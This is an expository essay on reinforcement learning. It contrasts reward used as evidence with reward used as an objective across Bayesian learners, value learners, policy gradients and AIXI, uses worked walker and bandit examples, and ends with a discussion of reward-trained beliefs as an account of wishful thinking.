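# Learning World Models and Policies from Reward: What It Means for Feedback to Update an Agent's Beliefs

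## World models, policies and the two uses of reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting. After each action, the agent receives a single number, the reward, which measures how well things went but doesn't show what the agent should have done. A chess program that loses may get −1, with no indication of which move was the blunder or what move would have been better. Learning to recognise cats from labelled photographs is easier because every photograph comes with the right answer.

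An agent can respond to a reward by changing what it expects of the world, what it does, or both. A child who burns a hand on a stove learns that stoves are hot and learns to keep away from them, and everyday speech treats this as one lesson. But an agent may stop touching the stove without forming any expectation about heat, or it may learn to expect the heat and touch the stove anyway.

A further distinction, less often noticed, is whether a learning rule uses reward as evidence or as an objective. When reward serves as evidence, an agent that expected 0 and got −1 corrects its expectation, while an agent that expected −1 has nothing to correct. When reward serves as an objective, the learning rule strengthens whatever preceded a high reward and weakens whatever preceded a low one, whether or not the agent expected it. Either process can change a belief. It is much stranger for a belief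 to change because something unpleasant came after it than because it predicted badly, and it is an open question how reliable a guide to the world such a belief would then be.

### The agent and its environment

In the standard theory, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. By assumption, what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and the expected rewards r(s, a) describe the environment completely. This set-up is called a Markov decision process.

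The agent's policy, π, maps its state to an action. The policy may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The value function, V(s), is the expected sum of future rewards from state s if the agent follows that policy. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Values of state-action pairs are called Q-values.

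Since the value of a state includes the value of wherever the agent goes next, values of neighbouring states have to agree with each other. The Bellman update enforces the agreement:

V(s) ← Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The new value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the expected next state. Suppose the first stretch of a mountain path always brings reward 0 and leads to a bridge, and the bridge has value −0.34. With γ = 0.9, the update carries the bridge's negative value back one step, setting the value of the start of the path to 0 + 0.9 × (−0.34), or about −0.31.

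Most agents do not see the full state of their environment. A robot's camera may show the kitchen but not what is in the cupboards, for example. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore defines a policy on the whole history of past observations and actions. Even when an agent can see the full physical state, past transitions can help it work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can compress its history into a belief state, which gives a probability for each state it might be in. To update the belief state, the agent carries the old probabilities forward through the transition probabilities, then uses Bayes' rule to reweight each state by how probable the new observation was in that state.

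### World models, and learning with or without one

"World model" is a loose term. Zhu finds it applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions jointly, and adds that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model. Zhu also defines the term broadly, as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

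That broad usage suits an introduction to the field, but if every policy that copes with its surroundings counts as a world model, we can't meaningfully ask whether reward has changed an agent's beliefs or only its habits. We can ask this under a narrower usage, in which a world model is whatever in an agent predicts what follows from a state and an action. In formal work, this means an estimate of the transition probabilities, often with an estimate of the rewards.

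*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum likelihood as the simplest way to obtain a world model. The agent adopts the estimate that makes its experience most probable. For a small table, it does this by counting outcomes, without using reward. If 40 of 50 crossings of the bridge ended in the village, the estimated probability of that outcome is 0.8.

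Model-based learning uses a world model, usually to simulate actions before taking them. Dyna, an old and still influential algorithm, simulates steps with its learned model and updates its value estimates as if those steps had happened. Model-free learning uses no world model and updates values or a policy directly from experience. Many researchers hold that model-based learning needs less experience because simulated steps generalise beyond the data. In a doctoral thesis, Young (2024) objects that this cannot be the whole explanation, since learned value functions also generalise beyond the data. Young offers theoretical and empirical results to show that generalisation through a world model is, in a certain sense, more powerful.

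The label "model-free" is slightly misleading. It is usually applied to actor-critic learning, in which the "actor" is a policy and the "critic" is a running estimate of how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from whether that estimate rises or falls after an action. Abram Demski points out in the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* that although no part of such a system learns to predict observations, the critic still learns to predict one quantity, future reward.

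### The policy-gradient rule

Some learning rules contain no prediction at all. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of them under the name REINFORCE. In its plainest form the rule is one line:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇_θ log π(a | s; θ)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and α is the step size, a small positive number. The agent sampled action a in state s and then received reward r. The last factor, ∇_θ log π(a | s; θ), is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the size of the reward. When rewards come late, the sum of the rewards after the action replaces r.

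The rule works because each step is a noisy sample of the direction in which expected reward rises. If q(a) is the average reward of action a, the policy's expected reward is Σ_a π(a) q(a), and its gradient is Σ_a q(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), that gradient is also the average of r · ∇log π(a) over the actions the agent samples. Williams proved that the adjustments follow the gradient for tasks with immediate reward and for certain limited kinds of delayed reward.

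The noise can be severe. Demski compares the rule to a board of directors that sees the company earn 100K in a quarter and, with no idea whether that is good, gives the chief executive a fraction of it, even though the executive may have deserved to be fired. If the board does this often enough and the company keeps getting into similar situations, the undeserved bonuses cancel out and the deserved ones remain.

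Practitioners reduce the noise by replacing r with r − b, where b is a baseline, often the average reward so far. This changes individual steps but not the average step, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero.

### What changes, and how the reward enters

When an agent learns from reward, the learning can change its world model or its policy, and the learning rule can use reward as evidence or as an objective. These two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations.

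| | The world model changes | The policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward as evidence** | Bayesian learner | Value learner whose policy follows from its estimates |
| **Reward as objective** | World model trained to raise reward | Policy gradient |

A Bayesian learner holds several hypotheses about the world and shifts probability towards those that made the observed reward likely. Whether the reward was desirable does not affect the shift.

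The value learner is a less obvious case. It keeps an estimate Q of the reward each action brings. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward received, by the rule Q ← Q + α (r − Q). Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. The agent does pursue reward, but only through this fixed rule for choosing actions. The learning rule only makes the estimates more accurate, and the policy changes because the estimates change.

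A more recent design, the Decision Transformer, belongs in the same cell. As Zhu describes it, the network learns from recorded behaviour to predict the next action from what came before and the total reward still to come. It is trained only to predict accurately. High reward becomes an aim when the network is used, as someone enters a high total as the condition and the network outputs the actions that go with it.

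In policy-gradient learning, the objective is built into the learning rule. The parameters change in whatever direction makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. Accuracy plays no role in this update because the agent makes no prediction that could be accurate.

The remaining case is a world model trained to raise reward. Suppose an agent first forms a reading, an internal classification of its situation such as "danger" or "safe", and its action may depend on that reading. If the reading is partly random, REINFORCE can train the agent to form readings that lead to more reward, with the sampled reading replacing the sampled action in the formula. Williams stated the rule for networks with random units, and it applies whether a unit moves a leg or detects a wolf.

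Designers of large systems mostly keep reward from directly reinforcing the model's predictions. MuZero and Muesli, two game-playing agents from DeepMind, both learn a model that predicts rewards, values and the agent's own policy several steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the target for the predicted reward is the reward the environment actually returned, high or low, so reward serves as evidence. Muesli also has a policy-gradient objective, but it does not update the model. However, both agents build the targets for the predicted policy by looking ahead for high-value moves, and errors against those targets do update the model. A preference for reward therefore still reaches the model indirectly, as something to predict.

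The same researchers also tried letting value estimates correct the model. In their "reverse" update, the agent adjusts its model until the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the predicted next state agrees with the value it already assigns to the present state. This damaged the agent's value estimates in experiments on small random decision processes, repeated 30 times. A "direct" update, in which the model's predictions serve as the fixed target and the agent's values and model move to fit it, learned faster than Dyna. Although these are small artificial problems, the result is consistent with the idea that a half-learned value estimate is poor evidence about the environment. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that if an update can adjust both sides of the comparison, the model and the values could settle on zero reward and zero value everywhere. They hold the target fixed in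 the direct update to reduce this risk. They also keep training the model and the values on real experience, because neither is useful unless it is tied to the true environment.

### One walk, four updates

A single event shows how much the four learners differ. A walker assigns probability 0.3 to there being danger on a path. The danger, if it exists, is there every day. If there is danger, a walk brings reward −1 with probability 0.9. If there is none, a walk brings −1 with probability 0.1, since people can twist an ankle on a safe path too. Otherwise a walk brings 0, as staying at home always does. The walker goes for a walk and gets −1.

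*The Bayesian learner* compares two explanations for the −1. The probability of danger and a −1 was 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of safety and a −1 was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The new probability of danger is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79. This raises the predicted chance of a −1 on the next walk from 0.34 to 0.74.

*The value learner* has only an estimate of the reward from a walk, with no hypothesis about danger. Suppose its estimate starts at the same expected reward, −0.34, and its step size is 0.5. The reward was 0.66 below the estimate, so the estimate falls by half of that, 0.33, to −0.67. This is close to the Bayesian's new expectation of −0.74, which a step size of about 0.6 would have matched. If a ranger then reports that the danger has gone, the Bayesian can go back to expecting −0.1 at once. The value learner has no record of why walks are bad, so it can't use the report and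 must find out by walking.

*The policy-gradient learner* stores only its chance of walking, which starts at 0.50. One parameter θ sets that chance through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−θ), so θ starts at 0. The gradient of log π(walk) is one minus the chance of walking, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.5 and a reward of −1, θ changes by 0.5 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.25, and the chance of walking falls to 0.44. This update doesn't use the prior of 0.3 or the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1. It would have been the same if the walker had been certain of the −1 beforehand, whereas the Bayesian and the value learner would not have changed at all in that case.

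*The learner with a reward-trained reading* also has a parameter and an S-shaped curve, but here they set the probability that it reads the path as "danger", which starts at 0.3. The walker samples a reading before setting out, and REINFORCE adjusts the parameter afterwards with the same step size of 0.5. If the reading was "danger", the gradient is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the parameter drops by 0.35 and the probability of reading "danger" falls to 0.23. If the reading was "safe", the update makes "safe" less likely, so the parameter rises by 0.15 and the probability of "danger" rises to 0.33.

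So the same −1 lowers the probability of "danger" in one case and raises it in the other, and what decides between them is what the walker happened to think. The event itself was nine times as probable under danger as under safety. A walker who read the situation correctly, went anyway and got hurt comes away less inclined to read it correctly next time. (If the walker goes out whatever the reading, the pushes in the two directions cancel on average, which leaves the reading to drift at random rather than to learn.)

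Such a reading may still track the truth when it affects the action, which it did not do in this example. If a walker who reads "danger" stays at home and one who reads "safe" goes out, the readings earn different rewards, and REINFORCE favours the reading that leads to the better action.

### Renaming the rewards

It can be hard to tell whether a real system is using reward as evidence or as an objective, because the two often push behaviour in the same direction. After the −1, the Bayesian, the value learner and the policy-gradient learner are all less inclined to take the path. A simple test to distinguish them is to add 10 to every reward, so that −1 becomes 9 and 0 becomes 10, change the learner's hypotheses and starting estimates to match, and run the same walk again. The path itself is unchanged, and the worse outcome is still worse.

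| Learner | Quantity | Before | After the bad walk, as −1 | After the bad walk, as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Probability of danger | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Value learner | Estimated reward of a walk | −0.34 (renamed: 9.66) | −0.67 | 9.33 |
| Policy gradient | Chance of walking | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Reward-trained reading, "danger" sampled | Probability of reading "danger" | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
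| Reward-trained reading, "safe" sampled | Probability of reading "danger" | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The Bayesian posterior does not change, because Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the observation under each hypothesis, and a 9 is now as probable under danger as a −1 was before. The value learner's numbers shift by 10, but its correction is still 0.33 downwards. The policy-gradient step changes sign. A walker who has just been hurt is now 90 per cent likely to go out again, because the rule strengthens any action followed by a positive reward, and 9 is positive. The reading also swings sharply, in both cases in the opposite direction from before.

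The renaming does no harm on average, so this does not prove that policy gradients are broken. At the starting odds, a walk brings 0.34 less than staying at home under either set of names, so the expected change in θ is the same, 0.5 × 0.25 × (−0.34), or about −0.04. Under the new names, a walker who keeps choosing will also collect 10s for staying in, and these lower the chance of walking by more than the 9s raise it. But the renaming does add noise, which is the reason for the baseline. If we subtract the average reward of a walk, −0.34 under the old names and 9.66 under the new, the bad walk lowers the chance of walking to 0.46 under both.

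With a baseline, a policy-gradient rule passes the test with 9 and 10, but it still uses reward the same way. Swapping the two rewards, so that the bad walk counts as 0 and the uneventful one as −1, shows this. The Bayesian still arrives at 0.79, provided its hypotheses are relabelled to match. The average walk is now worth −0.66, so a reward of 0 beats the policy-gradient rule's baseline by 0.66, and the chance of walking rises to 0.54. The value learner's estimate moves from −0.66 to −0.33, which is again a sound correction towards the reward it received. If staying at home, formerly 0, now counts as −1, the value learner's policy will choose to walk, but the objective enters in that choice, as it did before.

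Exchanging the two rewards is therefore the better general test, while shifting them to 9 and 10 shows most clearly how little the raw rule distinguishes good from bad. Renaming the rewards preserves the evidence they provide as long as different rewards stay different, but an objective depends on which number is larger.

### Three meanings of "feedback alone"

People who disagree about what an agent can learn "from feedback alone" are often talking about different situations.

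In the strictest sense, the agent observes only reward. The walker in the example sees no tracks in the snow and meets no ranger, and receives only a −1 or a 0 at the end of the day. Such an agent can still learn about the world, as the jump from 0.3 to 0.79 shows, but that update relied on hypotheses it already had. Without the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, a good deal becomes unknowable. For example, if danger comes and goes at random from one day to the next and is present on 30 per cent of days, the original likelihoods produce a −1 on 34 per cent of walks. A path where a milder danger is present every day and hurts the walker 34 per cent of the time produces the same rate. An agent that sees only its rewards can't tell these two paths apart, however many walks it takes.

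More often people mean that reward is the only training signal, even though the agent observes other things. A policy-gradient agent that plays a video game takes in the whole screen. The screen enters the learning rule as s, the situation in which the agent acted, but the rule does not train the agent to predict the next screen. A walker trained this way might learn to stay at home when it sees paw prints. Whether anything inside it then amounts to an expectation about wolves depends on what training happened to build, which the learning rule alone does not determine. MuZero comes close to this case. Its model runs on internal states, and Farquhar and colleagues note that nothing in the training error makes an imagined internal state match the one the agent will compute from later observations. An agent that fits its transition probabilities by maximum likelihood falls outside this meaning,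 because it learns those probabilities from observed transitions instead of from reward.

The phrase can also refer to selection among whole agents, as in evolution, where no individual needs to learn anything. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with fixed habits, 500 who always walk a dangerous path and 500 who never do, and a reward of −1 means death. About 50 of the 500 walkers survive the first outing, so the share of walkers in the population falls from half to roughly 9 per cent. The population changes even though no survivor does, and nobody has to work out which part of a dead walker was at fault.

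Demski treats evolution as a genuine case of learning a policy directly from its results, since the reproductive success of each genome is itself the measure of improvement. An engineer cannot simply copy the method, because artificial evolution needs someone to choose which candidates reproduce, as a breeder does, and a standard for choosing them. Demski also discusses a theoretical algorithm by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber that applies this kind of selection within a single agent. It runs through computable policies one after another, tries each for longer and longer, and spends a growing share of its time on whichever has done best. It has no world model and does no planning. Demski calls it "incredibly dumb" next to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment. The algorithm also needs an environment that keeps returning to the same states, which rules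 out a path with a cliff, because one policy's mistakes must not spoil the trial of the next.

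## Bayesian agents: reward as evidence about the world

The walker whose probability of danger rose from 0.3 to 0.79 had two hypotheses and one path to think about. A general Bayesian agent does the same thing with many more hypotheses. It begins with a prior, a probability w(ν) for each environment ν that it considers possible. Each environment supplies a likelihood, ν(e | h, a), which is the probability of the next percept e given the history so far, h, and the action just taken, a. A percept is everything the agent receives in one step, so it includes the reward as well as any observation. After each percept, Bayes' rule gives every environment a new weight:

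w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / Σ_ν′ w(ν′ | h) · ν′(e | h, a)

The new weights are the posterior, which is what the agent now believes. A reward of −1 enters the formula in the same way as any other observation, such as a paw print in the snow.

Whether a reward is good or bad matters only after the agent has updated its beliefs, when it computes its policy. It uses the posterior to find the action with the largest expected sum of rewards, and takes that action. No learning rule trains the policy. If the agent stops walking in the woods, it does so because its posterior has changed and the same calculation now gives a different answer.

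### Planning with beliefs that will change

The calculation is harder than it sounds, because an action can bring information as well as reward, and a good plan has to allow for what the agent will know later. The usual device is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes from work by Duff in 2002. It enlarges the state to a pair (s, β), the ordinary state s plus the current posterior β. For each action, the agent averages the predictions of all its environments, weighted by β. Once it has imagined a particular next state s′ and reward r, Bayes' rule determines the posterior β′ that it would then hold. In the original problem the best policy adapts to past experience, but in the enlarged one, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out, it depends only on the current pair.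 The agent can therefore use a Bellman equation of the familiar form:

V(s, β) = max_a Σ_{s′, r} P(s′, r | s, a, β) [ r + γ V(s′, β′) ]

Because β′ appears on the right-hand side, an action can be worth taking for the sake of the belief it leads to.

Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, describe this as turning a learning problem into a planning problem. On their account, a Bayesian agent faces no dilemma between exploring and exploiting what it knows, because it explores exactly as much as its prior makes worthwhile, which may be very little. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty whose removal would raise future reward. For example, a robot that earns reward for fetching coffee and knows where the coffee is has no reason to open the other cupboards.

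### Two arms

The effect is easiest to see in a bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" (as on a slot machine) with unknown payoffs. The agent sees only the reward from the arm it pulled, and the state never changes, so it only has to track its beliefs about the payoffs.

Suppose the agent knows that the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The second arm always gives either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the higher figure. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it values the second arm at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so it pulls the first. The reward of 0.5 is no evidence about the second arm, so the probability stays at 0.4. The agent therefore faces the same decision at every step, and it never tries the second arm or changes its belief about it.

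Now suppose the agent has two pulls left and plans for both. If it tries the second arm first, it gets 0.42 on average from that pull. It can then stay if the arm paid 0.9 or go back to the first arm if it paid 0.1, so the last pull gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 on average. The total is 1.08, against 1.00 for pulling the first arm twice. The arms and the prior are the same as before, but the agent now explores because its plan accounts for how the first reward will change its beliefs and its next choice.

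An agent that looks further ahead has more reason to try the second arm, but it may still never do so. With endless pulls and a discount factor γ, it tries the arm only if its probability of the higher payoff exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so an agent that starts at 0.05 never pulls the arm. If the arm does pay 0.9, the agent earns 0.4 less per pull than it could and never finds out, even though it follows the best policy for its prior.

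When payoffs are noisy, an agent can also start with a reasonable belief, have bad luck on the better arm and abandon it for good. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) credits this result to Rothschild in 1974 and a more general proof to Brezzi and Lai in 2000, and stresses that it depends on discounting. Kelly showed in 1981 that, without discounting, the optimal rule of the same type does learn completely. For Bayesian agents that look only one step ahead, *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) shows that the chance that a group of arms is never tried is at least the average margin, under the prior, by which the best arm outside the group beats the best arm inside it. This bound holds for any number of arms, but it can be loose. In the example above, the margin is 0.08 while the actual chance is 1.

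### What no amount of reward can settle

One pull would have corrected the agent's belief about the second arm, but there are false beliefs that no action can correct. If every sequence of rewards is as probable in one environment as in another, whatever the agent does, then an agent that sees only rewards multiplies its weights on both environments by the same number at every step. If it starts out thinking one is three times as probable as the other, it will still think so after a million steps.

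The order of rewards carries information that their average does not. Suppose there is danger on the walker's path with probability 0.3, and chance decides this either once and for all or afresh every morning. Either way, 34 per cent of first walks go badly. But the probability that the first two walks both go badly is 0.25 if chance decides once and 0.12 if it decides every morning. A walker who keeps going out can therefore tell a permanent danger from a changeable one by reward alone. The walker cannot learn from reward whether the harm comes from wolves or from loose stones, if both would hurt equally often and in the same pattern under every possible routine.

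This ignorance doesn't matter to an agent that only maximizes reward, because two such environments also give every policy the same value. It does matter when someone asks the agent about wolves, or when a farmer starts paying for wolf sightings. Seeing paw prints would let the agent tell the two environments apart.

### AIXI

AIXI is the most ambitious version of this kind of agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it from two existing theories. Sequential decision theory shows how to act when the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies a prior for when they are not. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, and its rule for choosing the action at step k fits on one line:

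a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [ r_k + … + r_m ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^{−ℓ(q)}

It is easiest to read from the right.

- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so it represents one possible environment.
- The condition under the last sum admits only programs that output exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m. The percepts before step k have already happened, so a program that got any of them wrong drops out. This is the Bayesian update.
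- The weight 2^{−ℓ(q)} is the prior, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program of 100 bits counts eight times as much as one of 103, which builds in a preference for simple explanations.
- The square brackets hold the sum of rewards from now until step m, the end of the agent's lifetime.
- The alternating max and Σ signs are the plan. At each future step the agent averages over the percepts it might receive and assumes it will then choose the best action in light of them, as in the two-pull calculation.
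- The arg max at the front picks out the action that begins the best plan.

Reward therefore has two roles in the rule. Past rewards serve only as evidence, since they appear only among the percepts that a program has to reproduce. Future rewards also appear in the square brackets, as the objective. As long as the agent cannot tamper with its own percepts, wanting a high reward does not influence which programs it believes.

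AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but other agents can do better in particular environments. AIXI is also uncomputable, so researchers can only run approximations of it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

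### Beliefs protected by caution

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can make mistakes that no amount of experience would correct, even though it gives some weight to every computable environment. Their proof uses a construction they call a dogmatic prior.

A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, such as always sitting still. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, and let "hell" be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent sits still but gives reward 0 forever once the agent does anything else. The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to hell and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95% confident in hell once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

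While the agent sits still, every percept is equally probable under hell and under ξ, so its belief in hell stays at 95 per cent. It therefore assigns probability 0.95 to receiving no reward if it gets up. Even if the other 5 per cent brought the maximum reward of 1 at every step, getting up would be worth at most 0.05 on average. As long as the expected value of sitting still is above 0.05, it is the only optimal action. The belief in hell may be entirely false, but the agent could only discover this by getting up, which the belief makes irrational.

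Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI will stick to a policy that gets one bit in three right, while random guessing gets one in two. A short-sighted agent, which cares only about the next reward, succeeds at this task because the prospect of eternal punishment can't deter it, although short-sightedness kept the agent in the bandit from learning.

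A bad prior does no comparable harm to an agent that only predicts. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad prior, whereas an agent that acts sees only the consequences of the actions it took. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but there is no such guarantee for actions it never takes.

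The objection that nobody would choose this prior is fair. Leike and Hutter say that the machine behind it should count as unnatural, but they could not find a definition of "natural" that excludes it. With ε = 0.05, the rigged machine needs at most five extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one, so it does not penalise the true environment heavily. Requiring short translations in both directions still leaves open which machine should be the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the theorem to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ. The extreme case is contrived, but the agent that gave the better arm a probability of 0.05 had an ordinary prior and was stuck for much the same reason.

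A designer can force the agent to explore, as Lattimore's BayesExp does. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine supplies the prior. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to reduce its reward or put it in danger. The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its present situation. An agent in a trap that no policy can escape therefore counts as doing as well as possible.

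### Bayesian learning without a model of the world

All the agents so far have assigned probabilities to environments, but Fellows and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent does not need an explicit world model.

Their agent keeps a Q-function over histories and actions, and learns about a single number:

b = r + γ max_a′ Q(h′, a′)

The quantity b is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, given the new history h′. The agent has a prior over possible distributions of b and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then adjusts Q until each value equals the average b under its posterior. Fellows and colleagues prove that this average equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a Bayesian agent with a world model, so an agent that solves the problem completely is Bayes-optimal. They also show how to convert a prior and model of the environment, under some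 smoothness conditions, into a prior and model of b that lead to the same policy.

The advantage of b is that it is one-dimensional, however complicated the world is. Fellows and colleagues cite a calculation that estimating a bell-shaped distribution to a given accuracy takes 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten.

Earlier model-free Bayesian methods did not achieve this. Some plan as if the agent's current belief will never change, so they value the second arm at 0.42 on every future pull and never try it. Others average the values the agent would have if it knew the truth, which amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. With two pulls left, that makes the first arm worth 0.5 + 0.66 = 1.16 and the second 0.42 + 0.66 = 1.08. The agent therefore pulls the first arm, expecting to know about the second by the next pull, but it learns nothing from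 doing so.

Fellows and colleagues tested their method on a 7 × 7 grid with four victims to rescue and eight hazards, where the agent has to spend time listening for clues. A leading earlier method of the averaging type never learned to listen, but theirs did. Given a few examples of how movement and rewards work, the new method also learned to find all the victims immediately in later episodes. The grid is a small artificial world, and the practical algorithm only approximates the one in the theorem.

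Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, apply the same idea in a setting as general as AIXI's. Their agent, AIQI, has hypotheses about its own returns rather than about environments. Each hypothesis predicts how much reward will follow over the next H steps, given the history and an action. AIQI updates these hypotheses by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest predicted return, except for a small fraction of random actions. Since a return is known only H steps later, AIQI makes its inferences from returns spaced at least that far apart. Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance, AIQI with suitable settings eventually comes within that tolerance of the best value achievable from its current situation. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski had asked whether there could be an "AIXI of model-free learning". AIQI is a plausible candidate, although the proof covers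 only the long run and the agent depends on random exploration, so the problem of the inescapable pit applies to it too.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) interprets the 2023 result as implying that model-free methods implicitly encode a posterior over the environment's dynamics, and hence "a space of world models". Fellows and colleagues note that one hypothesis about b may correspond to several about the environment. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 followed by a worthless state gives b = 1, and so does a reward of 0.1 followed by a state worth 1. A posterior over b treats these two outcomes as the same, and the difference between them isn't needed for choosing actions. A Bayesian agent therefore needs a prior and something to predict, but it can act optimally without predicting what will happen next.

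### When the truth is outside the prior

Bayes' rule can only move probability among hypotheses the agent already has. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 on 60 per cent of pulls and 0 on the rest, but the agent considers only two possible rates, 90 per cent and 10 per cent. After 100 pulls with 60 successes, the evidence favours the 90 per cent hypothesis by a factor of about 10^19. The agent is now almost certain of something false, and further pulls will make it more certain. If another arm reliably gives 0.7, the agent will still choose the first arm, which averages 0.6. Exploration doesn't help, because the agent is already pulling the arm it is wrong about.

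Theorists rule this out by assuming a "grain of truth", which means that the prior gives some probability to the true environment. Most of the guarantees above need this assumption, but it is not sufficient, because the dogmatic prior also satisfies it. Demski cites the assumption as the reason for mostly setting Bayesian models aside. Fellows and colleagues say that estimates of uncertainty are useless if the agent's hypotheses do not reflect its environment. To address this, they use a flexible neural network to represent the distribution of b, so that the hypotheses can take almost any shape.

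AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment. This excludes any world that contains another AIXI, since AIXI is not computable. AIQI has a similar difficulty even when it is the only agent. Its hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own returns, but that distribution depends on its policy, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. This shows that this requirement is consistent, but no physical agent could use such an oracle.

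The other solution is to require less than a true hypothesis. Demski names two theories that do this, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. A logical inductor's probabilities need only be good enough that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. An infra-Bayesian agent uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and plans for the worst case that each allows. It might assume only that an arm pays off on at least half of all pulls, which is true of the 60 per cent arm on which the ordinary Bayesian failed. It would then value that arm at 0.5 and correctly choose the one that pays 0.7.

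## Beliefs trained to raise reward, and wishful thinking

An agent whose learning rule adjusts its readings to raise reward can form false beliefs because the truth is unpleasant. A Bayesian agent can also be badly wrong about the world, but never for that reason. Several writers have argued that the reward-trained agent would come to see the world as it wants the world to be, and that something similar explains wishful thinking in people. The argument holds only under certain conditions, which simple algebra can identify.

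### Ned and the spider

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes (2021) imagines a deity who redesigns the human brain so that one learning rule can adjust all of it. Whenever something very bad happens, the rule works back through what the brain has just done and edits the synapses to make the bad thing less likely to recur in similar situations. The deity tests this on a man called Ned. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

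The edits make camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as the deity intended. They also make him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and make his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Each of these changes would have made that morning's fright less likely, but only his reduced interest in camping keeps him away from spiders.

Byrnes's rule is backpropagation through time, which calculates how a small change in each connection would have changed the result. It can only trace causes through differentiable parts, and the deity has made Ned's brain differentiable but not the spider. The rule can therefore trace the fright back to Ned's eyes and visual system, but it can't trace a bite back to his failure to look, because that chain of causes runs through the spider. With a rule that learns from actual outcomes, such as REINFORCE, Ned would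 at least have a chance to learn that unseen spiders bite.

### Lions and tax letters

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, applies the idea to real people. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to believe what is comfortable, for example that a political programme failed only because its opponents sabotaged it. Alexander starts with someone who is mauled on a visit to "Lion Country". Reinforcement learning makes that person less inclined to plan such visits, which is the right lesson. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual cortex learned from the same signal, the person would stop recognising lions and eventually be eaten by one. Alexander concludes that the brain has behavioural regions, which learn from pleasure and pain, and epistemic regions, which don't.

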